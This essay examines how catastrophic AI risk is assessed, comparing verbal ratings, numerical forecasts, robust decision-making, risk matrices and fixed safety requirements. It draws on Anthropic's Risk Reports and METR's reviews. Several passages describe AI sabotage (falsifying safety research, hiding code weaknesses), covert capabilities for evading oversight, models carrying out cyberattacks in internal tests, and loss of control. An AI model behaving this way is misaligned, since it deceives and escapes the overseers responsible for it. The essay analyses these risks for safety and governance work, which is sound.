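In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that forecasters can do useful work without a clear reference class. Her main example comes from her employer, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. In December 2021 the site asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Commentators disagreed for weeks, and on 9 February Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The site's combined forecast was 34 per cent in mid-December, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

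This is a single success, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. Forecasters could watch Russian troops gather at the border, and they learned the outcome within three months. Hickman suggests judging AI forecasters similarly, by tracking who is repeatedly wrong about short-term progress. That would show who understands the technology, but someone could predict AI test scores well for years and still be badly wrong about extinction.

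Hickman also argues that numbers let people compare how they would change their minds. She imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 per cent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1 per cent chance, and now raises the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80 per cent chance, and moves only to 10.2 per cent. But the first person's figures are inconsistent. Before the attack, the possibility of it should already have contributed

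0.01 × 0.001 = 1/100,000

to the risk, which is ten times the stated total of one in a million. Words would have hidden this mistake, so the example supports Hickman's case for numbers better than she intended. It also makes clear how easily someone can write down probabilities without any evidence to constrain them.

None of this answers the argument about policy, because people subject to a burdensome rule could still ask why they should believe the forecast behind it. Hickman comes closer to an answer when she says that the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they also want forecasts of nearer events.

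### Does unreliability also undercut claims of low risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. A commenter on the essay asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. The objection is fair, because saying that a policy would raise the risk of extinction is also a forecast about extinction and needs the same kind of support as Hubinger's.

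Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who cite high estimates as grounds for limiting freedom must justify those estimates. They would examine low estimates just as strictly if anyone used them to justify restrictions. This explains why a government should not restrict AI merely because someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, but it does not show that leaving AI unrestricted is safe. If developers do cause a catastrophe, it will also kill people who never agreed to the risk, and a government that chose not to act would owe them a justification too. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to a later article by the pair, likewise disputes that "speculative risk" can be treated as a separate, low-priority category.

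The objection therefore shows that unreliable estimates don't imply a low risk, but it does not make the estimates reliable enough to justify a burdensome rule. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The commenter would add that the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. An easily met requirement to report accidents might pass both tests. A halt to AI development would fail the first if it did a lot of harm, and relying on accident reports alone could fail the second.

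## The case for scenarios and reasoned judgement in words

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks, but somebody has to describe that range first. Assessors who distrust probabilities usually do this with scenarios. They pick a few to represent the many ways things could go wrong and trace each one from the model to the harm, looking for evidence that each step would or would not happen. They then state in words how serious the risk is and explain why.

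Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 is a good example. One of its scenarios is sabotage, in which an AI model working inside an AI company or a government tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might falsify safety research results or hide a weakness in important code. Anthropic lists eight such pathways but gives no probability for any of them. Instead, it says it would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people checked their work closely, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

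Assessors then have to judge where the present situation lies between the two. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, but not fully reliably. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence, and it rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

A reader who thinks this is too optimistic can see which step to dispute. The two reference situations also stay useful when the model changes, because anyone who knows how much oversight the next model gets can place it between them. A figure of 0.1 per cent would offer these advantages only if it came with the same reasoning.

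A risk assessment can state its conclusion in words and still use numbers elsewhere. In a footnote, Anthropic defines a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as a proportional increase of 50 per cent or more. A 50 per cent increase would turn a 10 per cent chance into 15 per cent, or a 0.1 per cent chance into 0.15 per cent. Anthropic does not give the starting likelihood.

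### Choosing a policy without agreeing on probabilities

Sometimes the people responsible for an assessment cannot agree on a probability. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic writes of AI systems that automate research: "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, call this deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They use the term for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters.

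In robust decision-making, Lempert and colleagues start with the policies, whereas analysts usually settle the probabilities first and then calculate which policy is best. They run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for what its failures have in common. They prefer a policy that does acceptably across most of the futures to one that does best in the future they think most likely. RAND researchers later used this method to test the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The plan did badly mainly in futures that combined a drier climate, less rainwater seeping into underground reserves and a sharp effect of the climate on imported water. The agency could watch for those conditions and prepare for them without first agreeing on how likely they were.

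Here is a small version for AI, with invented figures. Each cell gives the net benefit of a policy in one future, with zero meaning no change.

| Policy | Models are easy to control | Serious but recoverable accidents | Models escape control unless people stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without restrictions | 100 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Release in stages and stop if tests go badly | 80 | 40 | −60 |
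| Halt development | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One way to compare the policies is by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given future. Across the three futures, unrestricted release has regrets of 0, 90 and 1,000, release in stages has 20, 0 and 60, and halting has 100, 40 and 0. Release in stages is the best policy in only one future, but it never falls more than 60 short. An analyst who wants to keep the worst regret as small as possible would choose it.

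So would many people who do assign probabilities. Leave out the middle future for simplicity, and let c be the chance that models escape control unless people stop early. Release in stages has a higher expected benefit than unrestricted release when

80(1 − c) − 60c > 100(1 − c) − 1,000c

which holds when c is above about 2 per cent. It beats halting as long as c is below about 57 per cent. Someone who puts c at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can therefore support the same policy. Analysts who use robust decision-making often finish with a calculation like this, to find out how likely the bad futures would have to be before another policy became better. A minister would only have to defend a wide range, which is much easier than defending 10 per cent. But a person who thinks c is 0.1 per cent would still have grounds to object, because release in stages gives up 20 units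 of benefit if models turn out to be easy to control.

The result also depends on the entries in the table. Suppose that tests give no warning in the third future, so that release in stages also ends at −1,000. The worst regret for release in stages rises to 1,000, and halting becomes the best choice, with a worst regret of 100. This holds whether the third future's chance is one in ten or one in ten billion, because the method does not use probabilities. Analysts can avoid this version of Pascal's wager by leaving out futures they find too implausible, but calling a future implausible is already a rough judgement of its probability.

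### From "very low" to "low"

Robust decision-making is used to choose between policies, whereas Anthropic's reports rate each risk. A rating of "low" is a judgement of likelihood and severity even without a number. The theory behind robust decision-making therefore supports the use of scenarios more than it supports the rating. Anthropic itself says, in the update log of its safety policy, that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

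Anthropic has rated the risk of sabotage several times. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called it "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February 2026 rating was nearly identical. In April, Anthropic assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*. On 14 August, the company raised the rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

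Readers can easily miss a difference of one adverb. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible". A reader who relied on that article would have seen almost no change in August.

The scenario had changed as well. February's definition of sabotage included harm that a model causes through innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. The August report renames the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which excludes such mistakes, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic therefore gave a higher rating to a narrower set of events. If it had kept the February definition, the increase would have been at least as large, but readers cannot tell this from the two words alone.

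In its August report, Anthropic corrected its February risk rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The same report disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company can thus admit that a verbal rating was wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the correction doubled the estimated risk or multiplied it by fifty.

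### How the August report builds its rating

Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm that it expects from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have prevented what they can. For the eight pathways, which it calls covered risk, it distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. The other two are unknown and severe. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of situations, so testers ought to come across it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The covered risk is then

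R = Σ p × h × u

where the sum runs over the three kinds. For each kind, p is the probability that it occurs, h is the expected harm if it does and u is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic fills in the terms with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (p) | Harm (h) | Is the harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Not rated | "Somewhat likely" |
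| Unknown and context-dependent | "Low", for probability and harm together | Included in the previous column | "Likely" |

Anthropic uses separate arguments to address the risks that the sum leaves out. It claims that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is "low".

Each likelihood term, such as "very unlikely", rests on further claims. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. Much of this reasoning depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the oversight Anthropic relies on. If a model could do that, the absence of bad behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of alignment. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then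 fail too.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the terms, and he doesn't know how to do that. The formula still helps locate the disagreement. Mowshowitz accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but rejects the claim that Anthropic would probably prevent the harm. He argues that Anthropic is unlikely to have done anything about pervasive misalignment it failed to detect. SaferAI credits the first nuclear risk study with letting reviewers challenge assumptions one at a time, and Anthropic's reviewers can do this without numerical probabilities.

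The arguments can also make a reader less confident in the rating. Mowshowitz had expected better arguments, and after reading them he was modestly less sure that the risk was low. A percentage alone would not have given him that information.

Mowshowitz's sharpest objection is that a developer that lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each one has not shown that it could deal with a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if the developer had not prepared for them specifically. He adds that the recent incidents at OpenAI, including the hack of Hugging Face, involved a lot of incidental harm, whereas Anthropic's pathways mostly describe models that set out to cause harm. Numerical assessments are also limited by the choice of scenarios.

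### What the product could be

Anthropic gives no numerical limits for its words, and in experiments people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. Suppose that "low" can mean anything from 1 to 20 per cent, and measure harm as a fraction of a full catastrophe. A product of three low terms then lies between

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

and

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or between one in a million and 0.8 per cent, a factor of 8,000.

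In Anthropic's own sum, fewer of the factors are small. Known misalignment has already occurred, so p is 1 and only the harm and the unprevented share are low. Anthropic does not rate the harm from pervasive misalignment, so a cautious reader would set h to 1. For context-dependent misalignment, it gives a single rating for probability and harm combined. The expected harm from each kind is therefore the product of two small numbers. If both numbers lie between 1 and 20 per cent, each product lies between 0.01 and 4 per cent, and the three add up to between 0.03 and 12 per cent of a catastrophe.

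This treats "very unlikely" like "low", which is probably too pessimistic. It also assumes that when Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a harm, the chance of failure is at most 20 per cent, which is probably too optimistic. The total would reach the top or bottom of the range only if all the verbal judgements were wrong in the same direction. That could happen, because many of them depend on the claim about covert capabilities.

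A 400-fold difference in risk can affect whether a release is justified. In February, Anthropic wrote that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", partly because it considered the risks low. In the earlier release example, the developer broke even at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A range of 0.03 to 12 per cent includes values above and below that threshold, so a reader could accept every word in the August table and still not know whether the release was justified.

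The final rating also does not follow clearly from the written argument. Anthropic concludes from its claims that the covered risk is "very low", but reports it as "low" because it has become less certain. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had to rate the total at least "low", because it rates deliberately created misalignment as "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He would call the overall risk "medium", though he thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. Because neither "low" nor "medium" is defined, it is unclear whether he and Anthropic disagree about the risk or only about what to call it.

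Raising a rating because of uncertainty is reasonable, since even a small chance of being badly wrong can account for most of the expected harm. But the rating then combines the level of risk and the uncertainty about it in one word. "Low" could now mean a risk that Anthropic understands well and considers low, or one that it thinks is very low but is less sure about. The February report stated both separately in its rating for novel chemical and biological weapons, which was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

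### What METR agreed to

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. It assesses separately whether a rating is right and whether Anthropic has justified it. METR (2025) agreed with the pilot report that the risk was very low. In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic had presented the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 clearly but that its reasoning was weak in several places. In May, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

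Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess is that the "low" rating is right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

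A reader can work out what that last doubt implies. Suppose, with invented figures, that before opening the report a reader is 80 per cent sure that the risk is low. If the risk really is low, Anthropic's methods lead to a rating of "low" 95 per cent of the time. If it is high, they still lead to "low" 60 per cent of the time. After seeing the rating, the reader should believe that the risk is low with probability

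(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86 per cent

The report has raised the reader's confidence by only six percentage points. If the methods missed a high risk only 5 per cent of the time, the reader's confidence would rise to almost 99 per cent. How informative the rating is therefore depends on how often Anthropic would have reached the same rating if the risk were high, and METR doubts that this would be rare.

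The agreement could also end quickly. METR calls the risk low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, and that reason gets weaker with every more capable model, whereas good alignment training might carry over to the next one. Anthropic also relies partly on limited capabilities, through its claim about covert capabilities, but it gives its alignment evidence more credit than METR does. They could therefore agree about Mythos 5 and disagree about its successor just because the successor is more capable.

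Anthropic and METR may not even agree now. If Anthropic thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and METR thinks it is 3 per cent, both might call it "low". A second METR review, published in November, shows how a number can reveal a disagreement. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for automated research at double the pace of AI progress before AI helped. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed it. In the same review, the two organisations agree that the catastrophic risk was low. Because the threshold is a number, readers can see that METR and Anthropic may have different estimates of the speed-up, but they cannot check whether both mean the same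 level of risk by "low".

METR's agreement still has some value, because METR read more than the public can. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions to the review. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

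If METR and Anthropic had both given percentages, readers could have seen whether they agreed. The evidence would have been no better, though, and METR would have found it just as hard to rule out a high risk. Anthropic could make a smaller change by defining its words, for instance by saying that "low" means a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance over the next year. It could keep its scenarios and arguments, and reviewers would know what they were agreeing to. The ratings would then be ordered categories with numerical limits, like those many companies already use in risk matrices.

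## Risk matrices and how they can misrank risks

People building a risk matrix decide how many categories of likelihood and severity to use and where each begins, then rate every cell, usually with a colour from green to red. They have to do both before placing any risks, according to *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015). Otherwise they could pick a colour to suit a particular risk. Here is a small invented matrix for disasters over the next ten years.

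| Likelihood | 1,000 to 100,000 deaths | 100,000 to 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 per cent | High | Very high |
| 1 to 10 per cent | Medium | High |
| Below 1 per cent | Low | Medium |

An assessor who thinks the chance of a disaster is between 2 and 8 per cent can place it on a risk matrix without settling on a figure. A team can rate thirty risks in an afternoon with a matrix, and Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, finds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. The result also fits on one page. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), made by emergency planners in the English county, shows dozens of risks on a single grid, including terrorism and food contamination.

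### The UK National Risk Register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), shows the register's 95 risks on a five-by-five matrix. The likelihood limits below come from the guide, and the examples for deaths and costs come from the *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

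| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2 per cent | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1 per cent | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5 per cent | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25 per cent | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25 per cent | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK's National Risk Register gives each risk one score for likelihood and another for impact, which also covers effects on areas such as public behaviour and the environment. Government departments score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely ones. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a cyberattack on data centres has the same likelihood score but scores only 3 for impact.

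For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood is the chance of the scenario happening at least once in five years. For deliberate attacks the period is two years, because those threats change faster. Both kinds of risk share one axis, so attacks look less likely than they would if they were also assessed over five years. A cyberattack with a 15 per cent chance of happening in two years scores 4. If the threat stayed constant, the chance over five years would be 1 − 0.85^2.5, or about 33 per cent, which scores 5.

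The top impact category has no upper limit. An explosion that killed 1,001 people and a pandemic that killed half a million would both score 5 for deaths. This makes the scale poor for comparing catastrophes, though it may be good enough for planning hospital capacity.

A single cell can also hide how unsure the assessors are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of a widespread digital outage anywhere from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the 25 cells, but the outage appears in only one of them on the summary matrix. The register does show the uncertainty on each risk's own page, as lines extending from the plotted point.

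AI does not have its own cell in the government's risk matrix. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or people's way of life. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers these risks and explains that their lasting and systemic nature makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". Its entry on AI describes job losses, an arms race between countries and AI helping people who want to make bioweapons, but does not score the likelihood or impact of any of them.

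Loss of control is harder to class as chronic, since it could begin as a sudden emergency. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer from February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the science department's separate AI risk register includes such scenarios, but he did not say how likely or severe the department thinks they are. The House of Lords Library describes both their likelihood and their severity as uncertain. Freitas Groff's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, which ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, would fall in four of the register's five likelihood categories, even before accounting for the much longer period they cover. A matrix doesn't need estimates as exact as a full calculation does, but assessors still have to know roughly which row and column to use.

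AI can still affect the register by making other risks worse. The guide requires departments to provide evidence of how AI contributes to emergencies such as cyberattacks. But the likelihood categories are so wide that AI could more than quadruple the chance of an attack, from 1.1 to 4.9 per cent, without changing its score.

### How a larger risk gets a lower rating

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compares matrix ratings with risk calculated as likelihood times severity. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than one in ten. They can also give the smaller risk the higher rating.

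The invented matrix at the start of this section does so easily. Suppose that an attack on the power grid has a 9 per cent chance of killing 90,000 people, and that an engineered virus has a 1.1 per cent chance of killing 110,000. The expected deaths are

grid attack: 0.09 × 90,000 = 8,100

virus: 0.011 × 110,000 = 1,210

Both likelihoods lie between 1 and 10 per cent, but only the virus exceeds the limit of 100,000 deaths. The virus is therefore rated "high" and the grid attack "medium", although the grid attack's expected toll is nearly seven times that of the virus.

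Some people reject expected deaths as a measure because they give extra weight to large disasters. That would hardly rescue this ranking. If the badness of a disaster grows as the number of deaths raised to a power a, the virus is worse only when

(110,000/90,000)^a > 9/1.1

which requires a to be above about 10.5. Someone with that view would consider a disaster with twice as many deaths more than a thousand times as bad.

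Risks in the same cell can differ even more. The cell for 1 to 10 per cent and 100,000 to 10 million deaths includes expected tolls from

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

to

0.1 × 10,000,000 = 1,000,000

Cox calls this range compression. A government that can address only one of two risks in this cell cannot tell from the matrix which to choose, even if one is a thousand times larger. A developer could cut the chance of a disaster from 9 to 1.1 per cent and see no change in the rating.

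Ratings also depend on how finely assessors divide up the scenarios. On the British scale, a 6 per cent chance of a serious cyberattack scores 4. If assessors split it into two separate attacks with a 3 per cent chance each, both score 3. A reader cannot easily undo the split. The international standard on assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, warns that users cannot add up the risks in a matrix, so no fixed number of "low" risks equals a "medium" one.

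Cox also worked out that a matrix can avoid the worst errors only if every risk in a red cell has a higher expected harm than every risk in a green one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a red cell therefore can never share an edge with a green cell, because two risks near that edge could be ranked in the wrong order, like the grid attack and the virus. This means the matrix needs at least three colours.

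Cox adds two more rules. A small rise in likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red, and risks with equal expected harm should have the same colour. No grid can fully obey the second rule, because the lines that join equal risks are curves and the cells are rectangles, so Cox enforces it only for red and green. A three-by-three matrix in three colours can then have only one design. Every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity is green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the other three are yellow.

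Cox's rules can make a risk matrix underrate unlikely catastrophes. The lowest likelihood category goes down to zero, so the rules require all of its cells to be green, however severe the harm. If that category covers everything below 1 per cent, a 0.9 per cent chance of human extinction gets the same colour as a minor accident, although its expected toll is about 72 million deaths. Developers can avoid this by adding lower likelihood categories, or they can break Cox's rules and accept that some negligible risks will get a high rating.

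### When the worst risks are the least likely

Errors are most common when severe risks are less likely than mild ones. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions. His example, as Vatanpour and colleagues describe it, is a two-by-two matrix that rates a risk "low" if likelihood and severity are both low, "medium" if one of them is high and "high" if both are. In the example, both scales run from 0 to 1, the boundary between low and high is 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity.

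| Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

In this example, the product of likelihood and severity is largest when the two are about equal, but the matrix rates those risks "low". Every "low" risk is therefore larger than every "medium" one. Using the ratings to decide which of a "low" and a "medium" risk is larger would always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time on average.

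Real risks rarely lie on such a neat line, but more severe harms are often rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk managers work hardest to prevent the most serious harms, which makes those harms rarer. The pattern is also common in nature. Large asteroids, for example, strike less often than small ones. People already use AI models for fraud and minor hacking, but AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed millions.

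The invented matrix underrates the rare catastrophe. An industrial accident with an 11 per cent chance of killing 1,100 people has an expected death toll of 121 and a rating of "high". An AI-assisted pandemic with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 9 million has an expected death toll of 81,000, almost 700 times higher, but a rating of only "medium".

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, but the matrix still correctly separated the two "medium" infections from the ten "low" ones. The researchers produced a ranking error only after adding four hypothetical data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Range compression did appear in the real data, where the infections rated "low"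 differed in risk by a factor of about 1,000. The study is small, and the researchers chose the severity values themselves, but it suggests that a negative correlation does not always cause misranking.

AI catastrophes may not fit the pattern for everyone. Someone who thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction would put that risk near the corner of the matrix where likelihood and severity are both high, and even a crude matrix would rank it above most other risks. The risk of misranking is greatest for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely but still worth preventing.

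### Better scales, and what they leave unsolved

Philip Thomas's master's thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), reviewed 30 oil-industry papers on matrices. He later wrote a paper of the same title with Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, the three found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. The lack of such a study is surprising for a tool that so many industry standards recommend, though it does not show that matrices make decisions worse.

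Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also showed that a ranking can depend on arbitrary design choices, such as whether 5 or 1 stands for the worst category. Many users multiply the likelihood and severity scores. If 5 is the worst, a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 3 scores 9 and ranks above a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 4, which scores 8. If 1 is the worst, the first risk's scores stay the same and the second's become 4 and 2. The products are still 9 and 8, but the lower product now marks the worse risk, so the ranking reverses.

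Logarithmic scales help with this. Each category on such a scale is a fixed number of times larger than the one before, so users should add the scores instead of multiplying them. Both risks then total 6 whichever direction the scales are numbered in, and they have roughly the same expected harm if the steps on both scales are the same size.

Equal steps also limit how wrong a ranking can be. If every category spans a factor of ten, a cell for 1 to 10 per cent and 10,000 to 100,000 deaths covers expected tolls from 100 to 10,000. Cells with a total score one point higher cover 1,000 to 100,000. Because these ranges overlap, the matrix can rank one risk above another whose expected toll is up to ten times larger. Cells two points higher start at 10,000, where the first cell ends, so the matrix always ranks risks two points apart in the right order.

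The British register roughly follows this design, with each category of likelihood or deaths about five times the one below it. A cell for 1 to 5 per cent and 41 to 200 deaths covers expected tolls from 0.4 to 10, a much narrower range than the thousandfold one in the invented matrix. But the guarantee fails in the top impact category, where an AI catastrophe would fall, because that category has no upper limit. Vatanpour and colleagues report that E. S. Levine, who proposed logarithmic scales as a remedy for range compression, still found matrices "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when severe risks are less likely.

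Talbot replies to the critics that examining a badly defined matrix without the information people put into it does not show how it performs in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, as long as the ratings inform decisions and do not replace them. They describe how water managers in Alberta score likelihood and severity numerically, then multiply the scores to place each risk on the grid. This probably avoids the worst ranking errors, but it relies on the scores being right.

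*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Bratvold would also drop matrices, but does not think the alternative has to be complicated. When people from the oil industry objected after a talk he gave in 2013 that matrices were good for communication, he answered that they lead to "the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

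### Matrices for frontier AI

The European Union's Code of Practice gives two example risk matrices, one with percentages and euros and one in words. By Cox's analysis, the first is better because a regulator who knows the limits of each range can calculate the smallest and largest expected loss in each cell, and so how badly the matrix could misrank two risks. The regulator cannot do either calculation with words such as "unlikely" and "high".

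Developers would mostly have to choose the limits themselves, since existing AI risk standards mainly address narrower systems, as Ziosi and colleagues note. To cover likelihoods from one in a million to certainty, and disasters from ten deaths to ten billion, a matrix with tenfold steps would need six rows and nine columns. A developer might find it simpler to drop a grid that large and report a band of expected harm for each risk.

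A smaller matrix can still be useful for screening, which means deciding which risks to study in detail. However, a rare catastrophe may get a middling rating and receive no further attention. A developer can prevent this by studying every risk in the highest severity category, whatever its likelihood. The developer will spend some time on scenarios that turn out to be negligible, but an error in the likelihood estimate will no longer exclude a catastrophe from detailed study.

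## The case for fixed safety requirements instead of probabilities

Studying every potential catastrophe, however unlikely, is a mild version of something engineers have done for decades. Aviation rules require an airliner to be able to keep climbing if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. A manufacturer cannot skip this test by showing that engines almost never fail at that moment. Engineers call this the deterministic approach: the regulator chooses a set of events, the system has to withstand them, and nobody has to agree on how likely they are. US regulators wrote most of their reactor rules this way, without the kind of estimates that WASH-1400 later introduced, as the NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) explains. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

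### Tools from nuclear power and aviation

A reactor's designers start from a list of accidents, such as a break in a main cooling pipe. For each one they calculate, using pessimistic assumptions, how hot the metal around the fuel would get, how far the pressure in the containment building would rise and how much radiation would reach a person at the edge of the site. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), the results must stay within NRC limits. The method is highly quantitative about consequences, but designers do not have to calculate how often pipes break.

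*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that reactor designers must also make sure the emergency cooling protects the core after a pipe break even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. Aircraft designers follow a similar rule. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells them to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that such a failure is not catastrophic. If they cannot show that two failures are independent, they have to treat them as a single failure.

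Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one. To escape from a reactor, radioactive material would have to get through the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the coolant piping and the containment building. Designers also add safety margins by making parts stronger than their calculations require, which gives some protection against conditions that nobody foresaw.

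### The nearest equivalents for AI

Capability thresholds, with the safeguards attached to them, are the closest thing AI developers have to a reactor designer's list of accidents. Reactor designers have to show that the plant stays within fixed limits in each accident, but AI developers rarely have such limits for their safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm.

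A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the probability of harm, which makes it similar to the rule about single failures. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want clear and verifiable limits for AI. Verification is easier if a red line forbids an action, such as connecting a model to the controls of nuclear weapons, because an inspector could check whether anyone has done it. A red line that forbids an outcome, such as loss of control, is harder to verify. No developer can show that the probability of losing control is zero, so somebody would have to decide what probability is low enough.

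Developers can also argue that a model is incapable of causing a harm, however many people try to misuse it. Touzet and colleagues describe a template for such inability arguments about cyberattacks. The developer breaks the claim down by attacker, method and target, and replaces untestable claims with related testable ones. For example, "the model cannot help criminals break into a power company" might become "the model fails these hacking exercises". If the model fails exercises that are much easier than a real attack, the developer has something like a safety margin, though it shrinks as models improve.

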